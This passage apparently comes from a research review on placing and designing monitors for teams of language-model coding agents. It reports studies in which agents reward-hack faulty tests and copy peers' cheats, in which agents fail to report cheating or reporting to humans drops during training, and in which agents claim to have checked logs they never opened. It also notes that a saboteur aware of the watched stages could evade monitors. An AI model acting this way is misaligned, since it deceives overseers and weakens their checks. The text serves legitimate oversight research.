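When the principal checks A and C together, it pays A enough to make working worthwhile even if C slacks off. This raises A's average bonus from 2 to 4. C can then rely on A to work, so C's average bonus stays at 4, the same as if the principal checked C alone. Paying A more to reassure C costs less than paying C more to reassure A, because A's effort is cheaper.

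The best groups may not be possible if the agents work in a fixed order and the principal can check agents together only if they are consecutive. In that case, agents with higher costs tend to go into smaller groups. In the example, if the order is A, B, C, D, it is best to check A with B and C with D. If the cost of working were 4 each for C and D instead of 2, it would be best to check A, B and C together and D alone.

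Halac and colleagues also find that if the principal can secretly pick one agent at random and check only that agent's work, the average bonus falls back to 12, the same as when it can check everyone separately. They regard the secrecy as a strong assumption, because organisations often have to set up performance measures before the work starts and the agents can see them. But a company with complete logs can choose whose work to examine after the agents have finished, so random audits of individual agents may be better than checking fixed groups when the checks don't have to happen before release.

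### Team size and the quality of supervisors

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many agents a principal should use and how strongly to reward them. The n agents are identical, and each chooses how much effort to make, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort. The principal sees only the team's total effort plus random noise with variance G(n)σ², where σ² is the general measurement uncertainty and G(n) grows faster than n. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a share b of the measured total.

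A larger share makes agents work harder but exposes them to more noise, and Ray assumes that they dislike risk. If each unit of output sells for q, the best share for a team of a given size is:

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

where r measures the agents' dislike of risk and c their cost of effort. Ray proves that the best team size falls when risk aversion, the cost of effort or uncertainty rises.

Suppose G(n) is proportional to n², the best team has 40 agents, and uncertainty then rises fourfold. The principal should reduce the team to 20 agents, which returns the noise to its old level and leaves b at q/2. If it kept all 40, it would have to cut b to q/5. Ray's summary is that the optimal team size varies with conditions while the optimal incentives do not. According to the propositions, this holds exactly only if G(n) is a power function, such as n² or n³. With other functions that meet the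 model's conditions, adjusting the team size reduces the change in incentives but doesn't eliminate it.

Ray then adds a supervisor, possibly also an AI agent, who can reduce the noise at a cost. The result about incentives still holds for the workers, but not for the supervisor, whose best share is √(n/2) times a worker's and so falls as the team gets smaller. Greater uncertainty therefore leads to less supervision, because the principal responds to it by shrinking the team. *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production* uses a different model, in which team size increases with project risk. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on the kind of uncertainty and how the model treats it.

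Ray also concludes that the best supervisors should manage the best workers. This follows from the profit formula when G(n) is a power function, though the paper has no separate theorem for it. If G(n) is proportional to n², halving the supervisor's costs doubles the profit of any team. If two teams would earn 100 and 10 with an ordinary supervisor, giving the better supervisor to the stronger team raises the total to 210, compared with 120 if the weaker team gets the better supervisor.

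An organisation that wants to catch failures might do the reverse. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of failures and another catches 60%, and one group of agents produces 18 failures while another produces 2. Assigning the better reviewer to the worse group catches 17.4 failures on average, compared with 12.6 for the opposite assignment. In Ray's model, the supervisor makes measurement more precise so that the principal can reward effort, and there are no rare and very damaging failures for a supervisor to prevent.

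### Which results apply to language-model agents

Much of Ray's theory predates language-model agents. Liang, Rajan and Ray (2008) found in *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations* that pay in human organisations can be unaffected by most conditions, and that workers' talent and managers' monitoring ability reinforce each other. The 2025 paper reinterprets an agent's effort as its use of computing resources, and its dislike of risk as a preference for safety or the danger of running out of budget. Ray illustrates the model with simulations but doesn't test it on real agents.

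A language-model agent may have no reason to care about bonuses or about the penalties in the audit games. The theory also fails to describe some people who work for pay. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. Many employees cheated more when monitoring fell, but a substantial proportion didn't respond at all. Their response was related to how they felt the employer treated them in general.

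Tirole's remedy for collusion is especially doubtful, because it relies on offering the monitor more than the worker can. Two agents that run on the same model might let each other's faults through without a bribe, either because they share blind spots or because training has given them the same tendencies. The principal would then have no bribe to outbid, and experiments with real agents would be a better guide than the theory.

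Planted faults remain useful because they measure what a reviewing agent catches, whatever the reason it misses the rest. They are also easier to use with software than with people. The company can give the same agent a change with and without the planted fault, several times each, to see whether the fault affects its review. An agent that starts each task with no memory can't learn from earlier tests what planted faults look like.

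The company can also measure correlated errors, which these models mostly leave out, by giving all four reviewing agents the same planted faults. If each agent misses 10% of the faults and their errors are independent, all four will miss only about one fault in 10,000. If they all miss the same 10%, the other three reviews will catch nothing that the first one missed.

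## Experiments on where to place monitors in teams of language-model agents

To decide where to put its monitors, a company has to work out where its past failures began. The origin is known when researchers plant a fault, but experiments with teams of language-model agents suggest that the origin of a natural failure is hard to find even with a complete record of what happened.

### Finding where a failure began

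In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark for identifying which agent and step caused a team's failure. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. For each run, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. The agents ran on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), so current agents may fail differently.

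Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on the benchmark. On runs averaging nine steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found the decisive step 52% of the time. On runs averaging 29 steps, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found it 39% of the time. The percentages for the longer runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, where one more correct answer would add almost four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

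The models were better at naming the responsible agent than the responsible step. On the longer runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar gap for every method it compared. Reviewers who use a model to trace a failure may therefore learn which agent's transcript to open but not which step to look at. Some failures also have more than one defensible origin. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs in Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark, have several acceptable answers.

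Part of the difficulty is getting an answer out of the model. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find the decisive step from the internal activity of small open models. On the shorter runs, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time with any of three prompts, while a probe found it 48% of the time. To use this method, a company would need access to the model's internal activity and labelled failures to train the probe.

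### A model of how errors travel

*AgentSoV* fits a statistical model to runs without faults and looks for deviations from it, instead of asking a large language model to find the fault. The idea comes from manufacturing, where engineers use "stream of variation" models to trace a defect in a finished product back to the machine that caused it.

The paper's example is a team that has to find which two capitals in Southeast Asia are furthest apart. An orchestrator plans the work, a web agent looks up the capitals, a coding agent works out the answer and the orchestrator delivers it. The researchers group these steps into three stages: retrieval, reasoning and final response. Two equations describe each stage k:

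x_k = F x_(k−1) + B u_k + H z_k + noise

y_k = C x_k + noise

The state x is a list of numbers that describes how the task is going, such as one each for retrieval, reasoning and verification, and nobody observes it directly. The input u is the information that enters the stage, such as the orchestrator's instruction, and z is any fault that starts there. The measurement y is what a monitor can get from the stage's output. The matrix F sets how much of the state carries over from the previous stage, B sets the effect of the input, H sets where a fault enters, and C sets which parts of the state the output reveals. The researchers estimate F and B from runs without faults, where z is zero.

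Suppose the web agent returns the wrong pair of cities. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a retrieval fault of size 1 changes the state by 1 in retrieval, 0.3 in reasoning and 0.2 in verification. Multiplying these changes by F gives the effects one stage later, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.32. A fault that starts with the coding agent would change only the reasoning number. The two faults leave different patterns, so the method can distinguish a mistake a stage inherited from one it introduced.

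To trace a failure, the method predicts what every output would have been without a fault and subtracts this from what the agents produced. It then searches for the faults that best explain all the differences together, with a penalty for blaming more stages. A stage with a large difference may get little of the blame if an earlier fault explains that difference.

### Choosing which outputs to observe

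With fewer monitors, some faults become impossible to tell apart. If a monitor could see only the reasoning number at the second stage, a retrieval fault of size 1 would look the same as a coding fault of size 0.45. *AgentSoV* therefore chooses the set S of at most b outputs that maximises:

log det(sum of I_l over the outputs l in S, plus ηI)

Here the matrix I_l measures how much output l reveals about each possible fault, relative to the output's normal variation. The tiny constant matrix ηI keeps the calculation stable. The determinant, det, is large only if the chosen outputs make the faults both visible and distinguishable.

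A simple case shows how this works. Suppose there are two possible faults, each output gives a single number, and the company can observe two outputs. Leaving out the tiny constant, the determinant is:

(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)²

where a₁ and a₂ are the effects of the two faults on the first output, and b₁ and b₂ are their effects on the second. Say that a retrieval fault and a reasoning fault would each shift both the coding agent's output and the final answer by 3. Observing those two outputs gives (3 × 3 − 3 × 3)² = 0, because either fault could have caused the shifts. A retrieval fault shifts the web agent's output by only 1, but a reasoning fault happens later and doesn't affect it at all. Observing the web agent and the final answer gives (1 × 3 − 0 × 3)² = 9. The rule therefore prefers a weak signal that separates the faults to a second strong one that repeats the first. It also has diminishing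 returns, so a company can search for a good set with the greedy algorithm.

### How well the method traces failures

The experiments tested the method on three systems. BFCL has a single agent that calls tools over several turns, and 103 of its runs failed. Its measurements are simple, such as the number of failed tool calls. Magentic-One has an orchestrator and three specialists, and 54 of its runs failed. For this system, the method turns the text of each instruction and reply into 16 numbers. In AEGIS, five agents make ten calls, and one call may use the results of several others. Each of its 156 test runs can contain more than one faulty agent, because its makers inserted the faults.

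The comparison methods were random guessing, GPT-5.5 with three different prompts, and MASC and OAT, which both learn what normal runs look like. The table shows how often each method found the exact step where the failure began or, for AEGIS, the exact set of faulty agents.

| Method | BFCL | Magentic-One | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11.7% | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.5, best of three prompts | 16.5% | 31.5% | 16.5% |
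| MASC | 5.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| OAT | 8.4% | 27.2% | 4.9% |
| State-space model | 37.5% | 39.3% | 46.8% |
| State-space model with F set to zero | 27.6% | 35.9% | 46.7% |
| Version trained on labelled faults | 36.9% | 36.3% | 33.6% |

The state-space model did best on all three, but on BFCL and Magentic-One it still missed the exact step more than 60% of the time. On Magentic-One, it found the step in only about four more of the 54 failures than GPT-5.5 did. A reviewer who read the three steps it ranked highest would have found the origin in 63% of the BFCL failures and 54% of the Magentic-One failures.

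Setting F to zero removes the part of the model that follows errors from one stage to the next. This reduced accuracy by ten points on BFCL, which has only one agent, but by three points on Magentic-One and almost nothing on AEGIS. For the version trained on labelled faults, however, it reduced accuracy on Magentic-One from 36.3% to 25.2%. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether modelling how errors pass between agents helps.

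The method's clearest advantage is how little compute it needs. Analysing a BFCL run took about 0.02 seconds on a laptop processor and used no language-model tokens, compared with at least 2.7 seconds for GPT-5.5. A company could use it to check every run. However, these accuracies are for failed runs, so they don't measure how many false alarms the method would raise among thousands of successful ones.

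### What happened with fewer monitors

On Magentic-One, observing 10% of the stages gave the same accuracy as observing all of them. On BFCL, observing more stages improved accuracy, so the number of stages a monitor can skip depends on how much the outputs repeat one another.

The Magentic-One result is encouraging, but the test covered only 54 failures. With a sample that small, an accuracy of 39% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a moderate loss from watching fewer stages could have gone unnoticed. Matching full observation also doesn't prove that the rule chose especially good stages, because a random tenth of the outputs might do nearly as well if the outputs are very repetitive.

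Watching more agents sometimes made the results worse. The researchers hid the outputs of one agent at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Accuracy fell most when they hid the web agent on Magentic-One or the fourth agent on AEGIS. It rose when they hid the first or fifth agent on AEGIS, apparently because those agents' outputs obscured the signs of a fault. The guarantee for the greedy algorithm assumes that adding a monitor never does harm, and these results violate that assumption. A company should therefore test whether each monitor helps, even if it costs nothing to run.

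Failures also didn't always begin at the most influential stages. The researchers estimated a stage's influence by setting its input to zero in the fitted model and calculating how much the final output would change. On Magentic-One, average influence ranged from below 0.1 at some stages to about 1.1 at the twentieth. The stages where failures began averaged about 0.5, and many were below 0.3. A company that watched only the most influential stages would miss many of the stages where failures began.

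An input's influence also weakened with distance. The input just before a failure had an average influence of 0.40 on the stage that failed, compared with 0.13 for the input four stages before. If errors weaken in the same way, a monitor at the end of a long pipeline will see little sign of an early mistake. These figures come from a linear model, though, and nobody checked them by rerunning the agents without the inputs.

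Reviewers could skip faults that a later agent corrects. On AEGIS, the method flagged a repair when the deviation shrank from one agent to the next. It detected 75% of repairs this way, while random guessing would have detected 66%. When it counted only reductions of at least a fifth, it detected 63%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Faulty agents in different team structures

*AgentSoV* measures where a monitor provides the most information, but a company also needs to know where a fault does the most damage. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems of two to five agents. Two systems were linear, with work passing in one direction along a chain. Two were flat, with agents exchanging messages as equals. The other two were hierarchical, for example with a judge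 above two debaters.

The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged which of two answers was better. The researchers created faults in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes errors the others are unlikely to detect. AutoInject changes the agent's messages directly, and by default puts errors into a fifth of the lines in every message. The other agents weren't told that one agent was faulty.

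Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because the agent at the top sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the advantage is unclear, however, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies.

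The comparison may also favour hierarchies. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, while one linear system and one flat system did only coding, where faults did the most damage. The task mix can't explain why flat systems did better than linear ones, because it was the same for both. In the main tests, the faulty agent in a hierarchy was always one of those doing the work, so the result doesn't show what happens when the fault is in the chokepoint agent, which makes the final decision.

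A smaller test on coding compared faults in agents that assign work with faults in agents that carry it out. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the team solved 22.0% of the problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. In Camel, a system of two agents, the figures were 25.3% with a fault in the agent giving instructions and 29.3% with a fault in its assistant. The differences are only seven or eight problems out of 164, but both teams did worse when the fault was in the agent that assigns work. The planner in the software company's pipeline has a betweenness of zero, yet a fault there could do more harm than a fault in any one coding agent.

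Plausible errors in code logic, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0, hurt results more than obvious errors such as broken syntax. In one example, agents in all six systems accepted a faulty line once it had a comment saying the bug was fixed. Obvious errors sometimes improved results, because another agent asked for a correction and the team fixed older mistakes at the same time. A monitor that mainly catches crashes and broken syntax may therefore repeat work the team already does.

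The researchers also tried adding an inspector, an extra agent that reads and corrects every message. They tested it on a linear coding system with three agents, which solved 76.2% of the problems normally and 43.3% with an AutoTransform fault. With the fault, the inspector raised the solve rate to 74.4%, instructing the agents to challenge one another's work raised it to 70.7%, and doing both raised it to 75.0%, which recovered 96% of the loss. But the software company didn't have the budget to check every message carefully.

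### Monitors that wait for a trigger

A company can also use an inexpensive signal to trigger checks while the agents are working. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) used an agent's own uncertainty as this signal. They call an agent "rogue" if its confusion can make the whole team fail, whether or not it has bad intent.

Their main test is a detective game. One agent knows what the culprit looks like and another knows what the suspects look like. They exchange facts until the first agent accuses someone, which ends the game. When an agent chooses a suspect, its model gives each option a probability p. The monitor measures how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy:

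entropy = −sum of p × log p

Entropy is zero if the agent is certain and highest if all the options seem equally likely. A small classifier estimates the team's chance of winning from the entropy, two related measures, and the turn number. The researchers trained it on 210 games and tested it on 180 others. If the estimated chance falls below a threshold, the monitor restarts the game.

Allowing one restart raised the share of games won by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In a second version of the game, where all agents had the same role, the gains were between 4 and 7 points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from Llama with 14 suspects and two restarts. On average, one restart made games 1.6 times as long in the first version and 1.4 times as long in the second.

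These gains came partly from restarting at the right time, not just from having a second chance. With Qwen, teams won 59.8% of games without a monitor and 70.1% with the best classifier. With the worst classifier they won only 62.0%, although the games were about as long.

Barbi and colleagues also read 50 cases where the monitor intervened. In nearly half, an agent had shared false information, and in another 28% it had got stuck repeating itself, lost track of its role or forgotten a fact. They found no clear problem in the remaining 24%, so these alarms may have been false. A false alarm in a game adds a few extra turns, but a coding agent might lose hours of work if a monitor restarted its task.

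Results were less certain in a simulation where agents share a stock of fish. Teams running on Qwen 1.5 110B kept the stock alive in 11 of 20 games (55%) with the monitor and 7 of 20 (35%) without it, but the margins of error overlap widely. GPT-4o's teams always kept the stock alive. Their efficiency rose from 69% to 76% with the monitor, again with overlapping margins.

The method needs the model's probabilities, or at least those of the most likely words, and not every provider makes them available. It also needs training examples of both success and failure. An agent may show no uncertainty if it confidently believes something false or deliberately pursues a different goal.

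*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used simpler triggers. Its SupervisorAgent is a language model that steps in only under fixed rules. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, it runs at every eighth step to check for wasted effort, and also after an error message, five identical tool calls in a row, a tool result longer than 3,000 characters or a final report from a subordinate agent. The supervisor can approve the step, give advice, correct or shorten what the agent sees, or have another agent verify a fact.

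On GAIA, the supervised system used about 30% fewer tokens, including the supervisor's own, which made up about 15% of the new total. It answered 50.9% of the questions correctly, the same as without supervision, and took 37% longer. Nearly half of the token savings came from shortening long tool results, which also caused nearly all the delay. Correcting errors mattered more for accuracy, but without it the system still got only about five fewer of the 165 questions right. The experiment shows that a simple filter can reduce waste, but gives little evidence that it prevents failures.

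The paper includes an example of an error that such a filter can miss. Agents had to answer a question about a story on the website of the company that made the dog harnesses in a photo. The supervisor noticed that an agent was paging through 82 pages of a blog and told it to search instead, and the team found the answer. The unsupervised team failed after a long search of a different brand's website. Choosing the wrong brand produces no error message or repeated action, so these rules wouldn't necessarily have caught it.

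Lin and colleagues warn that the filter may respond too rarely to stronger models, whose errors in logic can be subtle. Weaker models set it off more often with basic mistakes such as badly formatted tool calls. A company that upgrades its agents could therefore see fewer alarms without having fewer serious failures. To find out whether this is happening, it would need to audit a random sample of the steps that set off no alarm.

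### Larger teams and deliberate failures

The teams in these experiments were small, with one agent in BFCL, five in AEGIS, at most five in the systems that Huang and colleagues tested, and 46 in the software company. In a larger pipeline, several routes may carry the same error and many agents may see the same evidence, so the best share of stages to watch could be higher or lower than 10%. *AgentSoV* also requires someone to define the stages and measurements for each new kind of pipeline, and leaves automating this to future work.

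Most of the failures were accidental or belonged to known types. For BFCL, the state-space model used information about how four kinds of failure usually appear. Removing that information lowered accuracy only from 37.5% to 35.3%, so the method may still work on some unfamiliar faults. AutoTransform comes closer to sabotage, because it tells an agent to hide its errors from its teammates. But that agent didn't know where the monitors were and didn't try to avoid them. An agent that knew which tenth of the stages a company watched could do its damage in the others, unless the company randomly varied which stages it watched.

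The company could test its own monitor placement by inserting faults at different stages of a copy of its pipeline, where they can't affect customers. Knowing where each fault began, it could compare how many it traces to their source with all its monitors and with only some of them. With 500 faults instead of Magentic-One's 54 failures, the margin of error on an accuracy of about 40% would shrink from 13 points to about 4. If it included faults in the planner's instructions, it could also test whether monitors further down the pipeline detect code that correctly carries out the wrong task.

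## Experiments on language-model agents checking their peers

Coding agents read and build on one another's work, so they could report faults while doing their own tasks. Such peer monitoring would need few extra resources, cover every part of the pipeline, and use monitors that already know the work. Economists' main worry about monitors, that they will take bribes, may not be realistic for language-model agents, but experiments published in 2025 and 2026 point to other problems. Agents often copy cheating they see, fail to report it, assume that another agent is looking after the whole product, or miss the same faults as their teammates.

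### Cheating that spreads through shared work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before starting it. Every agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. Vaid told agents not to treat the test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

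Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

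Some agents on these teams cheated without having seen a cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, which Vaid traced to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Nobody controlled which agents saw a cheat in later rounds, and some problems may have led more agents to cheat whether or not they saw one. A further experiment fixed the contents of the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% on GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% on GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% on GPT-5.6 Terra.

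Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating passes between coding agents and can make a system send more tasks to the agents that cheat. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 in those tests, so a company shouldn't assume that all models from one developer resist it.

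Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a reviewing agent approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. The software company should probably keep rejected changes out of files that its coding agents can read, though Vaid didn't test whether that stops the spread.

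Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record had already marked it as accepted. A second warning also helped. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. The software company should therefore relay a peer's report to the other agents before its automated tests accept the change.

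### Sampling around a known offender

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid programmed one agent to cheat every time and 64 to submit honest code, and let the other 191 choose for themselves. The submissions were not labelled. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

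These rates suggest that reviewers who find an offender should next check the agents that read its work. Suppose the software company's reviewers catch a coding agent cheating, and the log shows that six others have read its code. At Vaid's rates, checking those six would turn up 2.6 more cheating agents on average. Checking six agents with no cheating neighbour would turn up 0.12, so each review of an agent that read the offender's code is about 22 times as likely to find cheating. The offender may also have copied the cheat from another agent, so reviewers should check the work it read too.

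The search should stay close to the original task and session. Vaid gave some agents a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. An offender's later work in a new session may therefore deserve less attention than its neighbours' work on the same files.

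Random audits are still necessary to find the first offender, but they may find it late. Reviewing eight of the 256 agents at random, about the 3% that the company has the budget to review, has a 3% chance of finding the planted cheater while it is the only one. The chance of finding at least one cheater rises to about 50% after the first round of copying and about 88% three rounds later, but by then nearly 60 agents are cheating.

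The company should leave the follow-up reviews out of its estimate of the overall failure rate unless it can weight them correctly. Otherwise, one cluster of cheats could make the whole pipeline look far worse than it is.

### Seeing a problem without reporting it

A peer that notices cheating is useful as a monitor only if it tells someone. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) measured whether agents do this in 420 teams. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth whose messages the researchers had written. The three agents had different coding tasks, each with a faulty test like those in Vaid's experiments. In a third of the teams, the fourth agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did.

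Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about this in 87% to 97% of their final reports, compared with 0% to 20% for the other five models. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash opened it more than 95% of the time but seldom told the user.

Ozer and colleagues told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. This made little difference to reporting, which was 31% with the notice and 29% without it. The share of agents that discussed their own tasks in the chat, which the instructions forbade, rose from 3.2% without the notice to 6.3% with it. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to, which could be useful to a company that wants peer reports.

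The announcement spread cheating much less than the shared code in Vaid's experiments did. When the fourth agent announced its cheat, 66% of the other agents cheated, whether or not they read the announcement, compared with 63% when it stayed silent. When it instead announced that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, 56% cheated. These averages hide large differences between models. Four of the seven cheated either almost always or never, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. A message describing a cheat also helps an agent less than working code for the same problem.

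Agents can check each other's work more often while reporting less to humans. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, and rewarded every agent for the group's result. During training, the share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Over the same period, reporting to humans fell and stayed low in two of three test scenarios. In one of these, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. The model kept refusing, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting outside the group, but they didn't test this.

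An agent can also report that all is well without checking everything. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) asked models to check their teammates' logs for misconduct, in this case a deletion. As the number of teammates grew, even frontier models sometimes opened only some of the logs and then made a claim about all of them. In control tests on a coding task, they reported the deletion whenever they opened the log that showed it, so their failure was in not opening enough logs. A simple program could catch these unsupported claims by comparing the logs an agent opened with the logs it reported on.

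### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Agents may do their own tasks well while nobody checks whether the finished product is safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coding agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the goals.

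Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

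The researchers suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. To measure it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and determine whether any agent ran the complete program on real data and whether any agent noticed that the program was missing sick patients. If one did, the model also determined whether an agent tried to fix the problem, passed it to someone else, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. The model had to support every positive answer with a quotation from the transcript.

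Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, and on average they noticed missed patients in only 27% of runs. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. When the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, this advantage fell to 3.9 points, so those behaviours could account for 84% of the gap. But the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, so they can't be sure the behaviours caused the difference. They also told the model that read the transcripts how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its answers.

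They then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, whether each coding agent had its own reviewer, the coding agents reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. It also didn't reliably help to tell the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, or to tell every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models but not others.

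In the most reliable remedy, the manager named one coding agent as safety lead, responsible for the complete program and allowed to change any file. The manager also wrote a document of safety requirements and shared it with everyone. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. For the news task, the score is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

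| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead made teams more likely to test the complete sepsis program and fix it. The document didn't change how often they tested it, and seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. On the news task, a lead alone had almost no effect on average, and a lead and a document together closed only about two-thirds of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of that gap. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead improved the work of teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents, and adding a document improved it further. All the models came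 from Anthropic, so other developers' models may respond differently.

The software company has the same weakness because its four reviewing agents each look at one change at a time. Making one of them responsible for each change would show which agent should have caught a given fault, but wouldn't ensure that anyone tests the merged product. The company could give that job to a safety lead with the power to block or repair a release.

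### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Even a reviewing agent that reads everything and reports what it finds adds little if it misses the same faults as the agent before it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

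This measure starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two checkers fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed one that comes closer. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

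Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of faulty changes. If their misses were independent, both would catch 64% of the faults and both would miss 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they agree on 87.2% instead, their CAPA score is (0.872 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.6. CAPA can also use the probability that a model gives to each answer, but for simple pass-or-fail verdicts and equal miss rates it equals the ordinary correlation between the misses.

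Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B rated a smaller Qwen model above Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. A reviewing agent may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

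If each checker misses a share m of failures and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each checker misses a share m = 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 13.6%. The second checker would then catch only 32% of the errors the first one missed, compared with 80% if their misses were independent.

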